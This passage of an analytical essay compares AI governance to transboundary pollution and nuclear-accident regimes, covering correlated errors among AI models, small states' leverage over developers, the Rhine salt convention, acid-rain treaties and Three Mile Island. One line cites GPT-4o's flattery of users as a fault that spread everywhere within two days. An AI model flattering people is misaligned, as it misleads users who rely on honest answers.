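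Newer models seem to be no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. To show what such a correlation costs, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

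n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

If 20 countries used 20 different models whose failures had a correlation of 0.56, the formula would give 20 / 11.64, or about 1.7 independent systems. This only illustrates how correlated failures can remove most of the benefit of variety, because nobody has measured the correlation for national failures, and picking the better of two answers is very different from running a hospital or a power grid. Buyers might benefit more from mixing less similar models. In the same experiment, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, although the small models were also much less accurate.

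Even the correlation between models' errors isn't enough to work out how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models answer four questions, each gets two wrong, and each pair shares exactly one error. All three models fail together if every pair shares the same error, but never if each pair shares a different one. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point and also measures joint failures directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. This 5.2% rate is about 2.5 times what the pairwise correlations predicted, though with only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

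A serious objection to this kind of evidence is that models may agree because they find the same questions hard, just as two students who both miss the hardest exam questions haven't necessarily copied from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 71 models, plus one more, and allowed for how hard each question was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity, because if similar models all fail a question, the analysis will classify it as hard. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated, and the correlation emerged as they added more varied models. They concluded that they could not tell which explanation was right. Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment, using the small open models to measure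 difficulty. The correlation among leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This partly answers the objection, but the questions that are hard for weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models.

If every model on the market misses the same rare disease, patients in all 20 countries suffer, whether the models are too alike or the disease is just hard to diagnose. The cause therefore matters less to the 20 governments than to the researchers, but it does affect the remedy, because buying a model unlike the others helps only if the models are too alike.

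Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and argue that monoculture is less harmful than most critics suppose. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This reasoning doesn't extend to accidents, since a wrong diagnosis in one country doesn't free up a correct one somewhere else. Their point that faults may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm than when outcomes depend on many does apply to accidents. So governments might reasonably prefer one well-tested model to 20 poorly tested ones, and they would then have even more reason to share the testing.

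### What each state can do alone

Harm from a shared product differs from spillover mainly because each state can protect itself by controlling its own market. A country downstream of a polluter can't clean the river by changing its own law, but a country with a faulty diagnostic model in its hospitals can order them to stop using it. Suppose the model's expected harm to a country is 5 and the loss from going without it is 3. The country gains 2 by banning the model, no matter what other governments do, and their choices neither harm nor help it. There is no prisoner's dilemma, so states have little need to promise each other restraint.

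The government may not know that the model is faulty. *Regulation*, a summary of the political scientist David Lazer's research, lists three ways one country's rules can depend on another's. States may compete for business, gain from having the same standards, or learn from each other's experience. *Regulatory Capitalism as a Networked Order* (Lazer 2005) treats the whole international system as a network through which states pass information. Common-mode harm mostly creates a need for states to learn from each other, through shared warnings and tests.

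Warnings help when a fault causes harm slowly. If a model gives bad medical advice and the harm shows up first in one country's health statistics, that country can alert the other 19. A fault that arrives everywhere in two days, as GPT-4o's flattery did, leaves little time for a warning, and only a test before release would prevent the harm.

Medicines regulators already share work of this kind. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) describes mutual recognition agreements, under which regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Before signing, they spend a lot of time examining each other's systems, because accepting a foreign inspection means trusting whoever carried it out. None of the agreements in force in 2020 covered the manufacture of advanced therapies, which suggests that regulators may be slow to extend this trust to the newest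 products, and AI models change much faster than medicines do.

If this view is right, common-mode harm should lead to international rules, but mostly ones in the middle of the ladder, such as technical networks and common testing standards. Treaties would be useful mainly where states have a reason to cheat. A government might hide a fault in a model that its companies export, so other governments could want a binding duty to report such faults. States might also leave the cost of testing to others, as with any best-shot good.

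Controlling the home market doesn't stop people from running downloaded models in private. It also gives a country little protection when a model's output crosses borders, as the Grok images did, so the arguments for mutual restraint still apply in that case.

### What a small state cannot do

The argument so far depends on a government being able to find out what is wrong with a model and do something useful about it. Many governments can do neither. They may have no staff who can test an advanced model and no access to its weights, and a developer that earns little in their country has little reason to change its product for them. They can refuse the model, but that is a poor choice if its benefits are large. In Tran's example of the Southeast Asian medical chatbot, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. The government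 may be able to punish only the local firm, even if the fault is in the model.

In 2026, events showed that foreign access to advanced models can be insecure. Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The order also covered Fable, a more limited public version, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reported that it applied to all foreign nationals. When the government began to ease the block after two weeks, it started with "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It later lifted the restrictions.

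Even close allies had trouble examining the model. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), a news report that draws on Politico, named Britain among the few countries that could run evaluations at first. Other governments had to rely on what the developer or another government told them. Winter-Levy says foreign governments fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still suffering its harms. Shared tests would save governments without access money, and would also give them results they could not get alone at any price.

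Small states could also pool their market power. Suppose a repair would cost the developer 10 and each country's business is worth 2 to it. One country's threat to leave wouldn't persuade the developer, but a joint threat by six would, because it puts 12 at risk. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better together than apart. But the repair would reach all 20 countries, so each would prefer to let six others make the threat. The developer could also offer one of the six a discount to drop out. The six would then need binding promises from each other, so common-mode harm can create a need for a treaty after all, though it would be a treaty among a product's users to put pressure on its maker.

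## The view that bargaining power and existing institutions decide

Besides a common interest in getting the model repaired, the 20 countries would need something that the developer or its government wants from them, and somewhere to negotiate. On the third view, bargaining power and existing institutions matter more than whether a harm crosses borders. A disaster contained in the United States could lead to international rules because the United States can press other countries to adopt them. Pollution from a powerful state could ruin a weaker neighbour's farms for decades without leading to any international rules.

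### Pushers and draggers

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, argued that a country's vulnerability to pollution damage and the cost of cutting its own pollution (abatement cost) determine how strongly its government supports international limits on pollution. Treating each factor as high or low gives four positions.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
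|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander: has little to gain or lose | Pusher: wants strict rules |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger: resists rules | Intermediate: wants protection but fears the bill |

They measured cost as a share of national income, so the same expense counts for more in a poorer country. They judged vulnerability to ozone loss by what governments knew in the early 1980s, before it became clear that the ozone layer was thinning most near the poles.

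A country can change position without any change in the pollution. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, give the example of West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their own forests. More governments also accepted strict rules on ozone-destroying chemicals as substitutes became cheaper, and some wanted the rules because their companies hoped to sell the cleaner technology.

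The theory has a mixed record. It largely predicted who would support the Montreal Protocol, but it explained only the pushers in a 1980s European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Countries in the other three groups mostly did little. Britain's environment department was willing to sign, but the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, overruled it. The political scientist Ian Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy, sorting 24 countries into three groups, and found that 11 behaved as expected. Random guessing would have got 8 right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven. *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, used four groups and found an exact match about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. The theory seems to work best when the costs and dangers are fairly easy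 to measure, as they were for ozone. It forecasts only what governments will ask for, not whether they will agree.

### Who pays whom

Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, try to explain what kind of agreement states make. When states harm each other, as on the Great Lakes, they can trade promises of restraint, and the agreement can cover that harm alone. This doesn't work when the harm runs one way. The Netherlands is the last country on the Rhine before the sea, so it can't threaten to pollute France's water in return. A victim in that position has to use incentives from outside the dispute. Strong victims tend to threaten sanctions, and weak ones tend to offer rewards.

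The United States has threatened sanctions against countries that hunt whales. Mitchell and Keilbach remark that the United States may yet decide that paying these countries works better, however repugnant that seems. In the ozone negotiations, trade restrictions would have had little effect on China and India because their potential home markets were so large, and richer countries offered them money instead. The payments then gave the richer countries a new threat, since they could stop paying.

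### Salt in the Rhine

The best-known case of victims paying a polluter began with potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France. Until 1931 the mines piled their waste salt nearby, contaminating the local drinking water. They then began discharging it into the Rhine through canals. According to Dieperink (2010), in *International water negotiations under asymmetry*, the local prefect allowed larger discharges to protect the groundwater from further damage. A domestic harm became a transboundary one partly because an official was protecting local residents.

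The Netherlands took about 65% of its fresh water from the Rhine. The salt in it spoiled the taste of drinking water, corroded pipes and threatened greenhouse crops. The Dutch asked for a freeze on the amount of salt, but France and Germany refused, arguing that the Dutch had a salt problem because they lived in a low delta with brackish groundwater. France did not need an agreement, since the river was the cheapest place for the mines to put their waste. The Dutch also had nothing to offer in return. They tried to link the issue to European farm policy, but on that they were on the same side as the French.

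During the negotiations of the 1960s and early 1970s, the Dutch quietly dropped the principle that the polluter pays and offered to share the cost. Dieperink considers this rational, because experts had estimated the damage to the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders. Ministers agreed on a formula in 1972, and five countries signed a convention in 1976. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (1985), three of them would pay 70% of the 132 million francs for the first stage, and France would pay the remaining 30%.

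| Country | Position | Share | Millions of francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Downstream, the main victim | 34% | 44.9 |
| Germany | Downstream of the mines, but also a salt polluter | 30% | 39.6 |
| France | Source of the mines' salt | 30% | 39.6 |
| Switzerland | Upstream | 6% | 7.9 |

Other countries therefore promised 70% of the cost of cleaning up pollution from French mines. This is close to what Mitchell and Keilbach would expect of weak victims, but Switzerland wasn't a victim. Dieperink explains its payment as a show of solidarity, and Germany's partly as a way to avoid Dutch complaints about German salt. In a survey Dieperink cites, the downstream state made side payments in 22 of 27 treaties on one-way pollution, so the deal as a whole was not unusual. The survey covered only treaties, though, so it can't show how often downstream states offered money without getting an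 agreement.

Under the convention, France was to inject some of the salt deep underground in Alsace, where residents feared for their groundwater. In 1979 the French government decided not to submit the signed convention to parliament because it expected to lose the vote. The Dutch recalled their ambassador, and Dieperink writes that Europe had not seen such a diplomatic clash since the Second World War. The Netherlands and Germany had already paid, and they left their money with France to show they were not giving up.

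The convention finally took effect in 1985. The following year the rock at one injection site could not absorb enough brine, and protesters occupied another. In 1988 the Dutch themselves rejected a French plan to store the salt above ground for 816 million francs. The countries settled on a cheaper deal in 1991. France would store salt only when the river was too salty at the Dutch border, and some of the money would go towards keeping brackish water out of a Dutch lake. From 1991 to 1998 this storage reduced the discharge by an average of 3.8 kilograms a second, against an original target of 60. The Rhine became less salty, but mostly because other discharges fell. Mitchell and Keilbach acknowledge that the agreement may have had little effect on France, but reply that they are explaining how states design agreements, not whether the agreements work.

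The Rhine salt case supports part of the third view. The Dutch had a serious spillover problem from the 1930s on, but they got no commitment to cut the mines' salt discharges until they offered to pay. Bargaining between governments explains only part of the outcome, however. French ministers were willing to take the money, but Alsatian residents blocked the plan because it would have put the salt back under their own land. Private Dutch parties later helped break the deadlock by suing the mines.

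The existing institution's contribution is harder to judge. According to *The Chlorides Convention*, published by the international commission for the Rhine (ICPR), the commission began work in 1950 and studied ways to dispose of the salt in the 1960s. It gave the Dutch a place to raise their complaint and produced figures that everyone could use. But it had existed for 26 years by the time of the convention. In its early years, France and Germany maintained that it could not even make recommendations to governments, and later it could make decisions only unanimously.

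### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They argue in a Chatham House paper that a crisis is most likely to produce durable international rules under four conditions: it harms the major powers alike, its causes are clear, a body has the authority to act quickly, and institutions for coordination already exist. Their list does not include how the harm reached each country.

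The paper's main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so the governments of those economies wanted similar things. Regulators understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. Central banks and finance ministries could use emergency powers without waiting for the usual approvals. They also already had places to meet, and even the Financial Stability Board replaced an earlier forum. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too but had little say in the rules that followed.

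COVID-19 is the paper's main example of failure. The official death toll passed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments argued about the virus's origin, competed for vaccines and mostly made their own plans. The World Health Organization was already weak and had no means of enforcement. The paper also mentions WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that led to domestic reforms but few international ones.

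This contrast is less clear than it looks. The financial crisis began in the American mortgage market, so other governments had an obvious country to blame. COVID-19 struck every major economy, so governments could have treated it as a shared danger. Someone applying the first condition in advance might well have expected more cooperation on the pandemic than on the financial crisis. If 2008 met all four conditions and COVID-19 failed them, comparing the two also can't show which condition mattered, and existing institutions might explain all of the difference or none of it.

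The outcomes are also open to dispute. After COVID-19, the World Health Assembly adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, whereas the financial crisis produced only soft law. Chatham House discounts the agreement because its guidance on crucial matters, such as fair access to vaccines, is missing or non-binding. This is reasonable, but it judges rules by what they achieve, and the Rhine convention would also do badly by that standard.

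### Source states and user states in AI

Nearly every country uses AI, but most notable models come from the United States and China. The two countries' best models are close in quality. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model's lead at 2.7% in March 2026.

Strict limits on AI would be expensive for both the United States and China. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, each country would be a dragger if its leaders thought the danger to their own people was small, and an intermediate if they thought it was large. An accident could therefore change either country's position even if it harmed nobody abroad, as damage to its forests changed Germany's. For now, according to Chatham House, the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights.

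Under Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory, countries with no large AI developers should be pushers because they have little industry to lose, but most are not. Chatham House finds that many care more about access to models and computing power than about regulating them. The theory can explain this if lost access counts as a cost, which would make these countries intermediates. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta defined the cost as the resources needed to cut pollution, so broadening it has the same weakness as adding new gains and losses to the spillover model after a prediction fails.

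Mitchell and Keilbach's argument implies different outcomes for different pairs of countries. The United States and China can harm each other, for instance with cyberattacks or accidents involving military AI, so on this argument any agreement between them should be narrow and reciprocal. The limited agreements they reached in late 2026 appear to fit. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work, so the November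 agreement is weak evidence for any theory.

Harm from an American or Chinese model to a country that only uses AI is closer to the Rhine case. The user country is usually the weaker side and would have to offer something, perhaps sites and electricity for data centres, or favourable terms for the developer's products. By contrast, a small state that hosted criminals using AI against American hospitals could expect sanctions, much as countries with lax money-laundering rules did. The victim's bargaining power could therefore determine whether it offers concessions or imposes sanctions in response to the same kind of attack.

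Judged by Chatham House's conditions, a comprehensive agreement after an AI crisis looks unlikely at present. Americans and Chinese probably rely mostly on different companies' models, so a fault in one model would hurt one country much more than the other, and the less affected country might see an advantage in that. Causes would be hard to establish because the companies hold most of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Governments lack the staff and legal powers to take charge quickly, and according to the paper, no international body is ready to manage a global AI crisis. In all four respects, the situation resembles the pandemic more than the banking crisis. Agreement is more likely after a failure within one sector, such as finance, where regulators already know each other and have recognised expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend drafting treaties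 in advance and giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, which would improve the odds of agreement if their diagnosis is right.

### Prediction or hindsight

The third view is partly a refinement of the first. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta wrote about pollution that crosses borders, and Mitchell and Keilbach begin with states that suffer from what other states do. Both works show that spillover leaves a lot undecided, including which governments will want rules and who will pay for them, but neither shows that it is unimportant. Only the Chatham House argument could apply without any spillover, because a common-mode failure that hurt every major power equally would meet its first condition.

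Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's argument makes the most testable predictions of the three, because researchers can measure vulnerability and cost before negotiations begin. It has predicted well on ozone and poorly elsewhere. Mitchell and Keilbach predict the form of agreements only "if any are devised", so a spillover that leads to no agreement doesn't count against their argument. Chatham House's four conditions come from a handful of crises whose outcomes its researchers already knew. Terms such as "clear causes" and "legitimate authority" are also vague enough that, after a failure, a critic could nearly always find a condition that wasn't met.

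Supporters could fix this by committing to predictions before the next crisis. The most informative case would be a serious AI disaster contained in the United States. The spillover view implies that Washington would regulate its own companies and that other governments would have no reason to make a treaty, unless the disaster convinced them that a later one could reach them. The bargaining view also allows that American companies, facing strict rules at home, would press Washington to impose the same rules on foreign competitors, and that Washington would be strong enough to do it.

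## Whether harm must be measured before states agree

The spillover view assumes that governments know roughly how much harm crosses each border. Nobody knew this when Scandinavian scientists first blamed their acid rain on other countries. European states made a series of commitments while they were finding out, and the order of events helps show whether states must measure cross-border harm before they agree to a treaty or only suspect it.

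### From a newspaper article to a treaty without numbers

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air and can come down hundreds of miles away. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that Europe's growing sulphur emissions were acidifying rain and lakes. He relied largely on a monitoring network started in Sweden in 1947 to study how rain fertilises crops. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that members of the OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

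That comparison showed only that pollution could travel far. It persuaded governments to pay for a study but not to cut emissions. Eleven countries took part in the study, and in 1977 the OECD reported that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in all eleven.

*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects recollections from officials who negotiated the convention on cross-border air pollution. The Soviet official Valentin Sokolovsky recalls that Britain still questioned whether acid rain crossed borders. At the end of 1978, the first results from the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), which covered both sides of the Iron Curtain, made Britain's position hard to defend. West Germany and France then argued instead that few countries had a serious problem and a convention was therefore not urgent.

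More than 30 governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in November 1979. They promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. The treaty contained no targets or deadlines because the polluting states would not accept any (Byrne 2015, *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*). By June 1981 only five countries had ratified it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ACID RAIN*.

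The measurements may have done less to bring about even this weak treaty than the dates suggest. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish official who later chaired negotiations under the convention, thinks the treaty can be explained only as a product of the Cold War. Both blocs wanted something safe to cooperate on, and air pollution was the only subject anyone proposed.

### Who sent sulphur to whom

EMEP's best-known product is the source-receptor matrix, a table that shows how much of the pollution landing in each country came from each of the others. Scientists also called it a "blame matrix". The extract below, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur, comes from the matrix for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce.

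| Where it fell | From Norway | From the UK | From Germany | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.7 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 50.9 | 74.3 |
| UK | 0.0 | 131.0 | 2.0 | 58.7 | 191.7 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 24.9 | 162.0 | 159.2 | 346.2 |

Norway produced only 5% of the sulphur that fell on it, so ending its own emissions would barely have reduced the total. The British sulphur that landed in Norway slightly exceeded everything Norway emitted that year. Britain produced 68% of the sulphur that fell on it and received almost none from Norway, so it had almost nothing to gain from a Norwegian promise to cut emissions. Germany was in between, at 47%. These figures date from after the big reductions, so they illustrate the method better than they show what negotiators saw in the 1980s.

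Instruments can measure how much sulphur falls but not where it came from. A computer model calculates its origin from the weather and each country's emissions. According to slides from MET Norway (2019), the institute runs the model about 250 times a year, covering five pollutants from each of 50 countries or regions.

The model also required data on where in each country the emissions came from. The Soviet Union refused to provide this, because a map of its emissions would have revealed where its industry was. Instead, Soviet scientists calculated how much sulphur crossed the country's western border and reported the totals for each 150-kilometre stretch. Other countries got the figure they most needed, although they had to trust the Soviet calculations.

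### A round number in 1985

In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. About 20 states signed a protocol to that effect in 1985. By then EMEP had been tracing sulphur for several years, but nobody had worked out how far emissions had to fall to protect lakes and forests. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, recalls that officials at a 1984 conference in Munich convinced themselves the target was achievable with a simple calculation that took an afternoon and evening. Equipment that cleans the smoke from power stations removes 80% to 95% of the sulphur dioxide, and fitting it to every station would cut most countries' emissions by about 30%. The target therefore came from what was feasible. Britain and the United States objected that it had no scientific basis, and neither signed. Björkbom concedes that their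 objection was correct.

Two important states had changed sides after learning that they were victims. A Soviet study in the 1970s found that several times more acid rain was entering the European part of the country than was leaving it for the west, and estimated the damage to farming at over $150 million a year. The Soviet Union then pressed for the 1979 convention and was the first to ratify it. West Germany had opposed the convention but switched in 1982 because of the damage to its own forests. The Soviet change may have had other causes. Björkbom suspects that Moscow backed the 30% cut to win over West Europeans who opposed new American missiles, and Sokolovsky says that the country already planned to cut emissions by at least 43%.

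In the German case, the evidence that changed the government's mind was about damage at home and was fairly weak. Grennfelt and colleagues describe the alarm about dying forests as often exaggerated, and scientists struggled to show that acid rain was the only cause. EMEP's figures mattered too, since a country that gets half its sulphur from abroad can't save its forests alone. But the figures had been available for years without persuading West Germany to act.

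Even when harm is well measured, a source state that doesn't want to act can always ask for more data. Joint American and Canadian reports confirmed in February 1983 that acid rain was a serious problem, but the United States had already begun a ten-year research programme to confirm the science. The two countries agreed on cuts only in 1991, a year after Congress had passed them into American law.

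All the parties to the 1985 protocol met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. This is weaker evidence that the protocol worked than it seems, because some countries that had not signed made similar cuts. Many countries were switching to gas or nuclear power anyway, and the collapse of communist industry caused much of the remaining reduction.

### Limits based on what nature can bear

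In 1988 the convention's members decided to base future limits on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive in a year without likely long-term harm. It varies with the soil, so scientists had to map it across Europe.

Negotiators first asked each government to set targets for its own territory. They gave up on this because the choices were arbitrary and one country's ambitious target could impose large costs on another. They then agreed to aim to remove the same share of the excess over the critical load everywhere, 60%. If a forest could bear 4 units of sulphur a year and was getting 14, the excess was 10 and the aim was to remove 6, which would still leave the forest getting 8, twice what it could bear.

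Modellers then looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would achieve this, which they could not have done without the source-receptor matrix. In an example from Sliggers and Kakebeeke, cutting emissions by 1,000 tons in the Netherlands reduces what falls on Germany by 116 tons, while the same cut in Poland reduces it by only 25. Making both countries cut by the same percentage would therefore be a wasteful way to protect German forests. The 1994 Oslo Protocol gave each country its own limit, and by one estimate this saved several billion euros a year compared with equal percentage cuts that protected nature equally well.

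| Year | What governments knew | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Sulphur crosses borders; first EMEP results | To try to reduce pollution |
| 1985 | Rough flows between countries, but not how big a cut nature needed | The same 30% cut for everyone |
| 1994 | Flows, critical loads and the cost of cuts in each country | A different limit for each country |

The promises became more demanding as the data improved. Britain, which had refused to cut by 30%, accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. Better data doesn't fully explain this, however. Björkbom says British resistance ended after the government defeated the coal miners' union and could deregulate the energy industry. Cleaning equipment also turned out to cost about half of what experts had expected in the early 1980s.

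### Ozone, and the advantages of not knowing

The Montreal Protocol followed a similar course, but faster. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In March 1985, states adopted a framework convention that required no cuts, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole, governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Stronger evidence against CFCs emerged within months, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

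Ozone negotiators agreed to limit CFCs because of the damage the chemicals were likely to do, without first tracing which country's emissions had harmed which others. They didn't need to trace it, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and governments could count and limit what they produced. Cheap substitutes for CFCs also helped.

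In theory, ignorance can even help. Suppose two states know that one of them is harming the other, but not which. As in the earlier example, safeguards would cost the source state 60 and prevent 30 of harm at home and 70 abroad. If each thinks it is equally likely to be the source, a promise that the source will install safeguards is worth

0.5 × (30 − 60) + 0.5 × 70 = 20

to each of them, so both would sign. Once someone measures the flow, the source knows it will lose 30 and refuses unless the other pays. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, note that earlier models had found this kind of uncertainty can help environmental treaties succeed. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, studied acid rain as a case in which governments were unsure of even their own costs and benefits.

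Ignorance about who was sending pollution and who was receiving it probably did little to help states agree on the acid rain treaties. The prevailing winds in Europe blow from the south-west, so Norway and Britain could guess their positions well before EMEP confirmed them. Britain used the remaining uncertainty as a reason not to sign.

### What a matrix for AI would record

An equivalent table for AI would have a row for each victim state and a column for each source state, with each cell showing the damage done in a year. Fraud is probably the easiest case because the damage is financial. Norway's row would show how much Norwegians lost to AI-assisted criminals in each foreign country. But the criminal, the company running the model and the model's developer may be in three different countries, so governments would need a separate table for each party whose conduct they wanted to control.

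Filling in the cells of such a table for AI would be harder than it was for sulphur. Modellers can estimate a country's sulphur emissions from how much coal it burns and how much sulphur the coal contains. All of that sulphur has to land somewhere, so they can check their results against the total. AI harm has no such total, and usage is a poor guide to it, because a million chatbot answers may do no harm while a single one ruins somebody. Researchers would also have to know what would have happened without AI, since many criminals would have used some other tool. Companies hold most of the usage records, and public reporting of incidents has large gaps.

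Intangible harm has no obvious unit. Analysts can count false accusations or fake images, but to add them up they must judge how bad each one is, and governments would probably disagree about that. Estimating a critical load would be harder still, because nobody knows how much fabricated news a country can be exposed to before its elections suffer, or whether such a threshold exists.

Delay can also make an AI harm harder to trace to its cause. Norwegian salmon catches were already falling in the early 1900s, and a scientist suggested acid water as a cause in 1927, forty years before Odén's article. Old records of rain and lakes were still useful because sulphur behaves the same way in every decade. But companies often replace AI models within months, so by the time a slow harm such as declining skills among doctors shows up, nobody may be able to test the model responsible. Odén relied on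 rain data that scientists had collected for another purpose. The AI equivalent would be to start preserving old models now and keeping good statistics on fraud, medical errors and mental health.

States may be able to agree on rules for scattered harm without tracing it to individual sources. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution covers pollution that travels so far that its individual sources generally can't be distinguished, so negotiators made each state answerable for the total from its territory. The same approach could work for AI fraud, because it is possible to know roughly which countries the criminals work from without tracing every theft. It wouldn't help with common-mode harm, where one AI product fails in the same way in many places, because knowing which product and version failed would be more useful than knowing which country it came from.

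The history of acid rain suggests that governments could begin to cooperate on AI before measuring how much harm each country causes. States needed some evidence that the harm from acid rain could cross borders before they would discuss it, but they agreed to share data, and then to make equal cuts, before they knew how much harm each was doing. An early AI agreement could similarly require every country to report serious incidents or test models before release. Governments would need something like a matrix of the harm each country does to the others only if obligations varied with that harm. Evidence of damage to its own people is more likely to persuade a reluctant source state to negotiate than a precise account of the harm it does to others.

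## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl compared

Governments adopted two conventions five months after Chernobyl, but took twelve years after Odén's article to agree on a weak treaty on acid rain. Much of the text that states signed in 1986 came from the response to Three Mile Island, which had more effect abroad than the usual account allows. The speed of the response to Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence for the spillover view than it looks.

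### What Three Mile Island changed in the United States

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but stuck open. Control-room instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping as steam. They cut back the emergency supply because the system seemed too full, and part of the core melted. According to the NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the highest dose anyone could have received at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, no more than people in the area get from natural sources in a year.

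President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In its October 1979 report, the commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment and called for fundamental changes at the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It thought the accident's main effect on health was mental distress among the plant's workers and people living nearby.

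The NRC published an action plan in 1980 that turned the findings of this and other investigations into a list of tasks. Plants had to retrain their operators, improve their instruments and tell the NRC about significant events immediately. The NRC set up an operations centre staffed day and night, and expanded its inspection programme until at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

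The companies that ran the reactors also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. They had good reason to watch each other, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

### What it changed elsewhere

The Three Mile Island accident also led to international action, though none of it was binding. In June 1979 the IAEA's board added emergency assistance and the exchange of safety information to the agency's work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes the agency's earlier role in emergency planning as minor. In the 1960s, governments had given up on an agreement to help each other after nuclear accidents. In 1982 the IAEA started sending teams to review the safety of working plants, and in 1983 it set up a system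 for reporting incidents.

Incident reporting is the kind of response the common-mode view predicts. In 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning. That warning would have been just as useful to a similar plant abroad, even though no radiation would have passed between the two.

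The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted to go further and proposed that government representatives draft a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. In February 1982 the IAEA's board asked a group of experts to study the options instead. Governments expected a treaty to take a long time, so they decided to write guidelines first and perhaps use them later as the basis for a binding agreement. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) set out terms on which one country could help another. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings to neighbouring countries.

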